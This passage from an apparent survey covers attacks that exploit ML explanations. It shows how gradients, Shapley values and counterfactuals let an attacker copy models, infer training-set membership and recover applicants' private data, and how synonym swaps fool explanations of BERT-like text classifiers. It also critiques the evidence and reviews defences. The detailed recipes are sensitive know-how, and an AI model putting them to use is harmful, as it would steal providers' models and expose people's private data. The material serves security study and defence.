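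Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead an analyst. The index gives only limited support for this, because it doesn't measure the size of the change. A model whose SHAP values change by 0.001 at every attack strength gets the same score as one whose values change by 1. A low score means weak attacks cause most of the change that the strongest attack causes, but even the full change may be too small for an analyst to notice.

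The comparison between the models is also uncertain. Random forests had the higher index in 16 of 20 runs with different random seeds, but XGBoost did on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack. The paper attributes this reversal to how the index scales the changes, and points out that XGBoost's SHAP values changed about ten times as much as the random forest's. But the XGBoost values are in log-odds and the random forest values are in probabilities, so the two can't be compared directly. A change of 0.1 in log-odds, roughly the largest average reported there, changes a probability by at most 0.025.

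The attacks also changed every feature independently. In real network traffic, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so some of the altered records could never occur. An attacker who had to send working traffic would have fewer ways to change either the prediction or the explanation.

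## Copying a model through its explanations

Explanations can also help with model extraction, in which a customer copies the model by querying it. Some attackers want to stop paying for the service or to sell a rival one. Others want a copy so they can practice further attacks where the provider can't see them. Most studies measure success by the number of queries and by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree.

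### One explanation can reveal a linear model

In the loan example, the lender approves applicants whose score, 2a − b, is at least 0, where a is income and b is debt. The gradient, (2, −1), reveals both weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that the gradient reveals the weights of every linear model. This also works if the service turns the score into a probability f, because the gradient is then the weights multiplied by f(1 − f). The refused applicant's score of −1 gives a probability of 0.27 and a gradient of (0.39, −0.20), and dividing that gradient by 0.27 × 0.73 recovers (2, −1). For a model of this kind with 784 inputs, one gradient replaces 784 ordinary predictions.

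Shapley values reveal the weights almost as easily. They were (1, −2) for the applicant with income 0.5 and debt 2, and (1.8, −1.8) for the applicant with income 0.9 and debt 1.8. Between the first applicant and the second, income rose by 0.4 and its Shapley value by 0.8, so its weight is 2. Debt fell by 0.2 and its Shapley value rose by 0.2, so its weight is −1. The attacker doesn't need to know the average applicant, because the averages cancel out when one applicant's Shapley values are subtracted from the other's.

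The nearest counterfactual under straight-line distance was (0.9, 1.8). This point lies on the approval line, and the change needed to reach it, (0.4, −0.2), is perpendicular to the line. The only line that fits both facts is 2a = b. The attacker can't tell whether the lender's score is 2a − b or 4a − 2b, but both give the same decisions.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact counterfactual is enough to copy any linear classifier, however many features it has, if the distance is differentiable, as straight-line distance is. If the lender adds up absolute changes instead, the counterfactual is (1, 2). The attacker then has a point on the line but knows only that income matters at least as much as debt. With p features, p + 1 counterfactuals are enough under this distance. The attacker uses the first to learn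 which way the counterfactuals move, then chooses the other starting points so that they lead to different places on the boundary. The same number is enough if the distance is the largest single change. For a lender with 20 features, the choice of distance therefore raises the number of queries needed from one to 21, which is not much protection.

Robust counterfactuals, which keep a safety margin from the decision boundary, double the number of queries needed, and the attacker must also know the size of the margin. But the extra queries only obtain the model's decision on each starting point. A service that explains a refusal has normally already given the customer that decision, so in practice the attacker may not need to make the extra queries.

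These proofs assume that the service always finds the exact nearest counterfactual and that the attacker can submit any real number for a feature, even a negative age. They don't cover categorical features such as occupation. Many counterfactual programs return only an approximately nearest point, so an attacker would usually recover the boundary less precisely.

### Gradients of neural networks

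A neural network's gradient changes from input to input, so one query no longer reveals everything. Milli and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units,

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ · x, 0),

where Aᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. Each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as the same units stay on, the network is linear, and its gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over those units. When one unit switches, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's wᵢAᵢ.

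The attacker picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find the h points where the gradient jumps. The difference between the gradients on either side of a jump gives one unit's weights, except for their sign. The attacker then uses another 2h queries to find the signs. The same jumps make heatmaps easy to falsify.

The attack takes O(h log h) queries, so the number grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units, h, and doesn't depend on the number of input features, d. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs needs roughly d times as many. The proof requires exact gradients, freely chosen queries and linearly independent weight vectors. The last condition means that the network can't have more hidden units than input features. Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question.

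A simpler method is to train a copy to match the original model's gradients as well as its predictions. With a convolutional network on MNIST, such a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on predictions alone needed 1,000 prediction queries. The saving in data is smaller, because each gradient contains at least 784 numbers, so ten gradients hold about as many numbers as 1,000 lists of ten class scores.

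The reduction in queries was also smaller for larger models. It was about a hundredfold for the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 but only about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18. Gradients helped very little when the attacker guessed the architecture wrongly and trained a ResNet-18 to imitate a VGG11. They helped more when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise. With noise, the MNIST copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while the copy trained on predictions reached only 71% after 10,000.

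MEGEX also needs no real images, but it trains a second network to generate useful queries. To improve this generator, the attacker needs to know how the original model's output would change with each pixel. Earlier attacks estimated this from large numbers of predictions, whereas MEGEX reads it from a gradient explanation. Oksuz and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while the earlier method needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached almost 92%. Even 2.5 million queries would be expensive on a service that charges per query, so MEGEX is more of a threat where queries are free or very cheap.

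### Training a copy on counterfactuals

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) presented the first attack of this kind. The attacker asks for a prediction and a counterfactual for each record, then trains a copy on the records and counterfactuals. The targets were neural networks trained on Adult Income, COMPAS and a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers. The table gives the copy's fidelity on Adult Income for attackers with different knowledge of the training data. The ranges include results with and without the attacker knowing the network's architecture, and with and without the service using training data to make counterfactuals, though neither factor made much difference.

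| What the attacker knows | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has similar records | 89.0–89.4% | 91.8–92.4% | 94.2–94.9% |
| How common each value of each feature is | 86.2–86.5% | 89.1–90.0% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Only the possible values | 81.6–82.3% | 82.6–84.3% | 83.7–85.8% |

An attacker who knows only how common each value is can therefore reach about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. Such statistics are often public, for example in a census. Fidelity rose further when the service returned several different counterfactuals for each query, but honest customers also benefit from that variety.

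For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on predictions for 8,059 real records, and it reached only 81.3%. This baseline looks faulty, because its accuracy on the true labels was 76.1% on Adult Income and 77.9% on the credit card data, almost exactly what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. The label-only copies had probably learned next to nothing. If so, the attacker in the last row of the table did only a few points better than a copy that always gives the same answer, and the experiment is weak evidence of how much the counterfactuals contributed.

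Training a copy on counterfactuals can put its boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the lender's program overshoots, so that the refused applicant with a score of −1 receives the counterfactual (1.1, 1.7), which has a score of 0.5. A copy trained on these two points tends to put its boundary halfway between them, at a score of −0.25. If the applicant's score had been −5, the boundary would tend to be at −2.25.

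*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects this by sending the first counterfactual back to the service and requesting a counterfactual for it. In the loan example, the second answer is (0.7, 1.9), with a score of −0.5. The two counterfactuals are equally far from the approval line on opposite sides, so their midpoint, (0.9, 1.8), is on the line. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair recovers any linear model. The attack requires a service that also tells approved applicants how to get refused, which they acknowledge is uncommon.

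The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments on two synthetic and three real datasets, and there is no proof. DualCF had the highest fidelity on all five with few queries, and the other methods caught up as the number of queries grew. The comparison seems to count each starting record as one query, but DualCF sends two requests per record, so part of its lead may come from the extra requests.

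On the real datasets, copies made with few queries were better when the service minimised straight-line distance than when it minimised the sum of absolute changes. The proof by Otto and colleagues suggests this is because counterfactuals that minimise the sum reveal less about the direction of the boundary.

### Exact copies of trees and forests

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes with thresholds such as "income below 0.7". A random forest does too, because combining the votes of many trees produces more boxes. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this structure to recover such models exactly.

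The attacker first asks for the counterfactual nearest to the centre of the whole input space. In an example with two features between 0 and 1, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The attacker splits the space at that threshold and repeats the procedure inside each part. When the service reports that a part contains no counterfactual, every input in that part gets the same decision. Once this is true of every part, the attacker knows that the copy agrees with the original everywhere, which training a copy on examples cannot guarantee.

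This attack requires more of the service than the other attacks do. The service must find the exact nearest counterfactual inside any box the attacker specifies, and reliably report when there is none. A bank that offers one piece of advice per refusal doesn't do this, though a tool that lets customers limit each change might come close.

With n thresholds spread over p features, the number of queries can also grow like (n/p)^p. Five thresholds on each of ten features would give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. The attack needed far fewer for the trees in the experiments. It usually took orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact attack on single trees that needs the service to identify the leaf each input reaches. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, probably because many of its trees are redundant. However, Khouna and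 colleagues tested forests only on COMPAS, which had five features.

They also reran DualCF and the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues on tree models. Both worked better with approximate counterfactuals, which were more varied, than with exact ones. A provider therefore can't rely on approximate counterfactuals for protection, because they stop attacks that recover the model exactly but help attacks that train a copy.

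### LIME and SHAP as a guide to queries

With a more complicated model, an attacker can't get the weights by dividing Shapley values. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, uses LIME or SHAP explanations to choose the next queries. The explanation shows which features matter most near a record, and the attacker changes those features to find inputs on the other side of the model's decision boundary. The attacker then trains a copy on the queries and the model's outputs.

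The researchers tested the attack on six tabular datasets with interpretable models such as logistic regression and decision trees. On a breast cancer dataset, 100 queries produced a copy very similar to a logistic regression model. The older attack they compared it with has no published query count for that dataset, so the reduction in queries is unknown. Complex trees required more queries and more varied starting records.

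AUTOLYCUS failed on images when LIME and SHAP scored individual pixels. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that these explanations weren't informative enough. That makes sense because the attack works by changing important features, and changing one pixel rarely turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

DTMEA, an attack by Yan and others, trains the copy to reproduce the original model's heatmaps as well as its predictions. This raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. A later attack applies the same idea to graphs.

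### Measuring what the explanation adds

The comparison that Oksuz and colleagues propose, with and without the explanation, gives what they call marginal leakage:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

M is a measure of success, such as fidelity, and A is the attacker. The attacker sees the predictions o and the explanations e, has background knowledge K and can send Q queries. A study can also fix the fidelity and compare the number of queries needed to reach it.

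The comparison by Milli and colleagues comes closest to this definition, because their two copies differ only in whether they also learn from gradients. The gains reported for DTMEA come from a similar comparison within one design. The MEGEX comparison is nearly as good, because the two attacks used closely matched networks and training.

The counterfactual attacks isolate the effect of explanations less well. Aïvodji and colleagues also changed the number of queries and used a weak baseline. DualCF made extra requests. Khouna and colleagues compared their attack with PathFinding, which follows a different procedure and gets different information from the service. The matched comparisons are therefore mostly on images, and a bank deciding whether to offer counterfactuals has to rely on weaker evidence.

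Otto and colleagues cite a 2005 result that an attacker can approximate a linear boundary from yes-or-no decisions alone, using a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the precision. A counterfactual improves on this baseline by making the copy exact and saving queries, but withholding it would not have kept the model secret.

### Defences against copying

As a defence, Ezzeddine and others added differential privacy to a program that generates counterfactuals. Differential privacy uses random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the copies' fidelity fell towards that of copies made without counterfactuals, and the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness as advice. This moves Δ in the formula towards zero, but the attacker can still learn from predictions. Differential privacy protects the people in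 the training data and doesn't by itself keep a model secret. It seems to help here because the noise hides the boundary.

Altering heatmaps has worked less well as a defence. In one test, small alterations changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's averaged gradients helped the attacker practically as much as raw ones.

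Processing the gradients protects better against MEGEX than against Milli and colleagues' attack. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients still helped the MEGEX attacker on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but less so on CIFAR-10. In *MEGEX*, a follow-up on integrated gradients, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) found that harder datasets require more exact gradients. Imprecise gradients may have done so little harm to Milli and colleagues' attack because their attacker had real images to learn from.

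Providers can also limit queries or look for suspicious patterns in them. These defenses make attacks like MEGEX harder and slow AUTOLYCUS down, but they can't stop an attack that needs only one gradient. Aïvodji and colleagues note that their attacker can choose all the queries in advance, so a few hundred of them may look like ordinary use. The attacker can also spread them over several accounts.

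Wang and colleagues suggest explaining only refusals, which would block DualCF's second request, but they didn't test this. This restriction wouldn't protect a linear model, because the attacker already has a refused point and an approved one and can search for the boundary between them. The attacker submits the point halfway between the two, reads the decision, and repeats this on the half that still contains the boundary. Ten such queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance.

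## Recovering private data from explanations

An explanation can reveal private data about two groups of people. The first is people whose records were used to train the model, such as a lender's past customers. The second is people who ask for a decision, because the explanation describes their data even if the model never trained on it. Membership inference threatens the first group, while most model inversion attacks that use explanations threaten the second. A defence can protect one group without protecting the other.

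### Measuring membership inference

Membership inference is possible because models usually fit their training records, called members, better than other records. Researchers often test attacks on a pool in which half the records are members, so random guessing is right about half the time.

Average accuracy on such a pool can make an attack look less or more serious than it is. An attack that identifies 1% of the members with near certainty and guesses about everyone else is barely more than 50% accurate, but those few people have lost their privacy. An attack that is right 95% of the time can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of the people checked were members. For example, if someone uses it to check 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in a hospital's training data, it finds 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in six of the flagged people was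 in the data.

Recent studies therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members found) at a fixed, low false-positive rate of, for example, 1% or 0.1% (the share of non-members flagged by mistake). With guessing, the two rates are equal. Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

### The size of the explanation

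The attack by Shokri and colleagues looks only at how much the numbers in an explanation vary. It classifies a record as a member if

Σ (φᵢ − μ)² ≤ τ,

where φᵢ is the explanation's value for feature i, μ is the average of these values and τ is a threshold. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. A small change to one of them then hardly affects the prediction, so its gradient is small. The attacker finds τ with shadow models, which imitate the target and whose training records the attacker knows. With three shadow models, the attack did nearly as well as with the best possible threshold.

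Overfitting explains only part of why the attack worked on some datasets and failed on others.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Failed |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Failed |
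| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | Failed |
| Adult Income | 14 | 85% | 85% | Failed |

The last two models perform about as well on new data as on training data, which leaves little for an attacker to detect. The image models overfit heavily, but their gradients vary so much from picture to picture that any difference between members and non-members is hidden. In tests on synthetic data, gradient size was almost unrelated to membership when there were up to about 100 features, but a connection appeared when there were thousands.

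Explanations may also add little to what the service already reveals. When Shokri and colleagues gave an attacker the model's loss, prediction and explanation together, the attacker did no better than with the strongest of the three alone. *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result on images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack on CIFAR-100 that used only the model's outputs found 0.5% of members. With explanations added, it found between 0.3% and 0.6%, depending on the method.

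*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) presents two attacks that use feature attributions, mainly against fine-tuned image models, and reports that they are much more successful than earlier attacks.

### The distance to the decision boundary

A counterfactual shows the attacker more directly how far a record is from the boundary. For the refused loan applicant at (0.5, 2), the nearest counterfactual was (0.9, 1.8), about 0.45 away in a straight line. If training has pushed the boundary away from past customers, those customers will tend to be farther from their counterfactuals than other people are.

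Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel tested this in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2023). One version of their attack uses shadow models to judge whether a distance is more typical of a member or a non-member. Oksuz and colleagues report that its results varied widely. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, it had an AUC of 0.679 with one counterfactual generator and found 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. It was close to guessing in several settings on Adult Income and a diabetes dataset.

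*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on EEG recordings, where adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. These accuracies are averages, so they don't show how many people the attacker could identify with confidence.

Both attacks require shadow models. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, presented an attack that doesn't, and that needs only one query for each person. It uses either a counterfactual or a LIME explanation. If LIME's linear model has coefficients e and intercept b, the attacker can calculate the distance from the record x to that model's boundary:

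d = |e · x + b − t| / ‖e‖,

where t is the score at which the decision changes. In the loan example, e is (2, −1) and both b and t are 0. The distance is 1/√5, or about 0.45, the same as the distance to the counterfactual.

Shokri and colleagues found no leak in LIME explanations and conjectured that perturbation-based methods don't reveal whether a record was in the training data. But they looked only at how much LIME's coefficients varied, and not at the intercept or the record's position.

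The attacker first needs about 30 to 100 records whose membership is known, perhaps from a leak or because the attacker contributed data to a shared model. The attacker uses these records to set the threshold and learn which side of it members fall on. Members were usually farther from the boundary than non-members, but they were closer with DiVE, which creates counterfactual images with a generative model.

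The table shows the share of correct answers on four datasets. The first column of results is for a simple attack that uses no explanation and answers "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. NICE, Wachter and Growing Spheres are counterfactual generators.

| Dataset | No explanation | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 69.2% | 85% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
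| Location | 66.1% | 71% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Texas-100 | 65.2% | 64% | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Adult Income | – | Near 50% | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

On Texas-100, the attacks with LIME and NICE did slightly worse than the attack without an explanation. An older attack that uses about 10,000 labels per person to estimate the distance scored 87.4% on Purchase-100, 89.2% on Location and 80.3% on Texas-100. Explanations therefore mainly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, because the service searches for the boundary instead. On images, the new attack was right 65.5% to 84.3% of the time.

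A failed search for a counterfactual can be a sign that a record was in the training data. On Texas-100, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members, probably because members were too far from the decision boundary.

Hamdache and colleagues don't report results at low false-positive rates, and they choose the threshold so that the attack is about equally accurate for members and non-members. At their best accuracy, 95%, a search for 100 members among 10,000 people would produce roughly 495 false alarms.

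### Changing the important pixels

Liu and colleagues use the heatmap to choose further queries. They change the most important pixels in stages and record how the model's confidence falls, then repeat the process starting with the least important pixels. They replace each pixel's value with a weighted average of its neighbours' values, which keeps the picture closer to the model's usual inputs. When important pixels change, confidence usually falls more for images in the training set than for other images. The attacker uses shadow models to train a classifier on these patterns.

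According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack had AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931 on CIFAR-100 across seven explanation methods. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found only 2.2% to 3.7% of members. In the hospital example, it would correctly identify two to four members and wrongly flag about 10 other people, so most of the people it flags would still not be members.

Part of the gain comes from the extra queries. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that changed segments of the picture without using an explanation, and it still did substantially better than older attacks. The seven explanation methods work very differently but gave almost the same AUC, which also suggests that the details of the explanation matter less than the extra queries.

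The attack still worked against MemGuard, a defence that hides the exact confidence scores by adding noise to them. The attack's AUC was 0.872 to 0.885 for the four explanation methods tested.

### Comparing 15 explanation methods

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) measured how much membership information 15 explanation methods reveal when the attacker sees only the explanation. To reduce the leak, they searched for safer settings for the methods with adjustable ones, such as dividing the picture into fewer segments for SHAP and LIME. For the other methods, they cut off extreme values, set weak values to zero and added random noise.

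The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the percentage of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, before and after these changes. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs. Anchors looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same, and occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4 → 14.2 | 43.3 → 20.0 | 80.8 → 0 |
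| Deconvolution (a gradient method) | 16.1 → 0.2 | 48.5 → 0.8 | 5.8 → 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9 → 0.3 | 16.4 → 4.0 | 43.5 → 15.9 |
| LIME | 10.3 → 0.1 | 10.3 → 1.1 | 21.5 → 0.1 |
| SHAP | 5.0 → 0 | 11.8 → 0.1 | 28.8 → 0.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.0 → 0 | 6.8 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 0 |
| Occlusion | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.2 |

Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the most vulnerable, but Anchors, a perturbation-based method, leaked the most on two of the three datasets. The ranking also changes so much between datasets that a developer could not safely choose a method from this table without testing it on their own model.

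The high rates before hardening may overstate the danger. The attack did poorly when the shadow model's members and non-members came from the same kind of data, finding only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10 with seven methods, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The stronger results came after Ben Hmida and colleagues took the non-members from a different kind of data. If the non-members in the final test differed in the same way, the attack may have partly learned to recognise the source of a picture.

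They also reported the best of 20 runs, and the attacker's shadow model was trained on part of the target model's training data. When the shadow and target models used separate data, the rate fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME, but changed by about 2 percentage points or less for the other five methods.

The defences reportedly reduce the usefulness of explanations by an average of at most 3.3%. But in this study, an explanation counts as useful if it stays stable when the input changes slightly. A blank heatmap would get a perfect score, so the figure doesn't show that the protected explanations still contain any information about the model.

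### Explanations that contain other people's records

Some explanations show training records directly, so the attacker doesn't need membership inference. Influence functions explain a prediction by finding the training records that affected it most. A training record often has a strong influence on its own prediction, so an attacker who submits a record and gets it back knows it was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues reconstructed almost the entire training set for data with many features. Their algorithm directs each new query to a region where the records already recovered have little influence. Records from minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

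Counterfactuals can also contain real data. NICE builds them from the record of a similar person who received a different decision, so some of that person's values may remain in the result. This allows the explanation linkage attack that Goethals and colleagues describe. For example, a refused applicant might recognise a neighbour from the age, job and postcode in a counterfactual, and then learn the neighbour's income from it.

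Naretto and colleagues found that a simple model published as a global explanation can reveal more about which records were in the training data than the original model does. Once other people have a copy, the owner can't take the published model back or limit the number of queries.

### From Shapley values back to the applicant

In the loan example, the Shapley values can reveal everything the applicant submitted. Each one is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is now the average of feature i. Anyone who knows the weights and the averages can rearrange this:

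xᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ.

The refused applicant's Shapley values were (1, −2) and the weights are (2, −1). Because both averages are 0, dividing each Shapley value by its weight gives the applicant's data, an income of 1/2 = 0.5 and a debt of −2/−1 = 2.

An attacker can find the weights and averages by applying for loans. The explanations for two applications with different incomes and debts reveal the weights, as in the earlier extraction example, and the same formula then gives the averages. The gradient, by contrast, reveals the model but nothing about the applicant.

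According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi show that an attacker who has exact Shapley values can recover the input to a linear regression model without error. Toma and Kikuchi also attacked nonlinear models by searching for an input that would produce the stolen values. The error in these attacks depended on the model and the search method.

Commercial services generally return approximate Shapley values, but approximation may not protect private data much. Suppose the lender rounds each value to the nearest 0.1, which changes it by at most 0.05. An attacker who divides the rounded values by the weights can still estimate income to within 0.025 and debt to within 0.05. Features with larger weights are easier to recover.

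Luo and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits records to learn how the features relate to the Shapley values, then uses that relationship to infer another customer's features from their explanation. The attack worked on neural networks, support vector machines and two kinds of tree model, and neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. It recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones, as expected from the loan formula. Luo and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who doesn't know how customers' data is distributed.

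The attacker still has to get hold of the other customer's explanation, for example from a stolen file or a post on social media.

### Rebuilding images and guessing hidden attributes

A heatmap also contains information about the picture it explains. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to reconstruct a picture from the target model's prediction and the heatmap. To train this network, the attacker needs a separate collection of pictures and the ability to query the target model.

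Reconstructions were better with heatmaps than with predictions alone. They improved further when the network kept the heatmap's two-dimensional layout instead of flattening it into a list, and when the attacker had heatmaps for several classes. If the service gives no explanations, the attacker can train a substitute model to produce them, which can still improve the reconstructions.

The usual measures of image similarity don't show how much privacy a person has lost. A blurred reconstruction of a face may score low but still be recognisable, and a high score may come mostly from the background.

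An attacker may want only one fact, such as a person's race or sex. Duddu and Boutet train a classifier on explanations for people whose attribute is known, then use it to infer the attribute from other people's explanations. On four datasets and four types of model, explanations revealed more about the attribute than predictions did. The attack worked even when the target model never received the attribute, because other features were related to it.

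When the model does receive the attribute, the attribute's own score may be enough to reveal it. In a linear model like the lender's, the Shapley value for sex would be positive for one sex and negative for the other, unless the weight on sex were zero.

In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested three defences against Duddu and Boutet's attack when the model receives the sensitive attribute as an input. Training the model on synthetic data reduced the attack's success in 48% of tests, and differentially private training did so in 44%. In the other tests of these two defences, success generally rose. Adding noise to the finished explanations reduced success in 119 of 128 tests, by up to 49%, and often brought it close to guessing.

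The tests of private training are limited because the private models had learned very little. On Adult Income they were at most 76.1% accurate, while about 75.9% of the people belong to the larger class. On the other three datasets, they also did about as well as always predicting the more common class, or worse. Their explanations still revealed people's sex and race. This fits the linear example, where the sign of the Shapley value reveals the attribute even if the model is useless.

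Adding noise mostly left the measures of explanation quality stable, but noise that hides a person's sex from an attacker should also change the explanation that the person reads. The measures may not have detected the damage. A customer who could request the same explanation many times could average out the noise, unless the service saved the first noisy version and returned it each time.

### What differentially private training protects

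In differentially private training, developers add the noise while the model is learning. Formally, take any two training sets that differ by one record, and any set of possible models S. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P(the first training set gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(the second gives a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If the models in S are those for which an attack flags the extra record as a member, the inequality limits the attack directly:

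true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can be expected to find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, which Ben Hmida and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate. Private training can still work better than the guarantee requires. In their test, it reduced SmoothGrad's leak on CIFAR-10 from 10.4% to 0.2%, but the model's accuracy fell by 10%.

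The guarantee also covers explanations if the service calculates them only from the private model and the customer's input, because later calculations can't restore information about the training records that private training has hidden. It doesn't cover explanation methods that use the training records again, such as influence functions or counterfactuals built from real customers' records.

This may be why ProtoDash, which explains predictions by showing examples from a dataset, still leaked 11.6% to 14.2% in DeepLeak's tests of private training. Anchors leaked 42% to 67%, which may be another sign that the attack was partly detecting where the pictures came from, something private training doesn't hide.

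Private training does not protect the applicant either. If the noise changes the lender's weights from (2, −1) to (1.8, −1.1), the refused applicant's Shapley values become (0.9, −2.2). Dividing these by the new weights again gives 0.5 and 2.

Protecting applicants requires less detailed explanations or tighter control over who sees them. A letter that names only the main reason for a refusal reveals far less than a list of exact values. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data, with encryption, restricted access and limits on how long the service keeps them. These controls don't protect customers who share their own reports, and few people would guess that someone could work out their income from a list of scores.

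## Text: changing words to change the explanation

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph invisibly, but any change to a sentence is visible, and even the smallest swap may read oddly or change the meaning. The attacker can use a gradient to decide which way to adjust a pixel slightly, but there is usually no word only slightly different from another. Attackers therefore try replacement words one at a time and keep the ones that work.

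For text, several tests replace the limit on pixel changes used for images. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar words close together, and the attacker picks replacements from a word's nearest neighbours. The new word must also be the same part of speech. A sentence encoder can then compare the meanings of the original and altered texts. Researchers often report perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so fluent writing scores low.

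### Swapping synonyms but keeping the label

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, adapted the image attacks to text. If A(s) is the list of importance scores for the words of text s, their attacker looks for the altered text s′ that maximises

(1 − r) / 2,

where r is the correlation between A(s′) and A(s), and the predicted class must stay the same. The result is 0 if the two lists have the same pattern, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites.

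The attacker blanks out each word in turn to see how much the explanation changes, then starts by replacing the word that changes it most. The attacker takes that word's 15 nearest synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech or change the predicted class. The attacker keeps the synonym that moves the explanation furthest from the original, then repeats this with the next word, stopping when a set share of the text has changed. Common words such as "the" are left alone. The attack needs only the model's outputs and explanations.

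The experiments used five datasets: news topics, two sets of film reviews, fake news and Yelp ratings. The six types of network included three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), which learn from large amounts of general text before training on a specific task. The explanation methods were gradient maps, integrated gradients and attention weights, which a network uses internally to set how much it draws on each word.

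The attack lowered the correlation more than random synonym swaps did for every dataset, model and explanation method. The encoder's similarity score for the original and altered texts mostly stayed above 0.7, where 1 means identical. In one news story, three swaps reduced the correlation to −0.07, while the model's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But one of the swaps replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which would change the story for a reader. The embedding probably puts the two names close together because they appear in similar articles.

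Choosing the right synonym mattered more than choosing the right word to replace. Going through the words in random order weakened the attack only slightly, but picking synonyms at random made it almost as weak as a completely random attack. Attention weights in transformers were harder to change than the other explanations, though BERT's later layers were more vulnerable than its earlier ones.

Texts altered to fool one model or explanation method also affected others, though less strongly. Ivankay and colleagues collected the most frequent swaps into a fixed list, which an attacker can apply without querying the target. The list reduced the correlations, but a reader would notice swaps such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "nouvelle" for "new". The list also seems to include swaps found by attacking the same models they tested it on, so it might work less well on an unfamiliar one.

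### How much of the change comes from the attack

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack on integrated gradients and LIME. The table shows the average rank correlation between integrated gradients explanations before and after the attack, for sentences from film reviews. A value of 1 means the words kept the same order of importance. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

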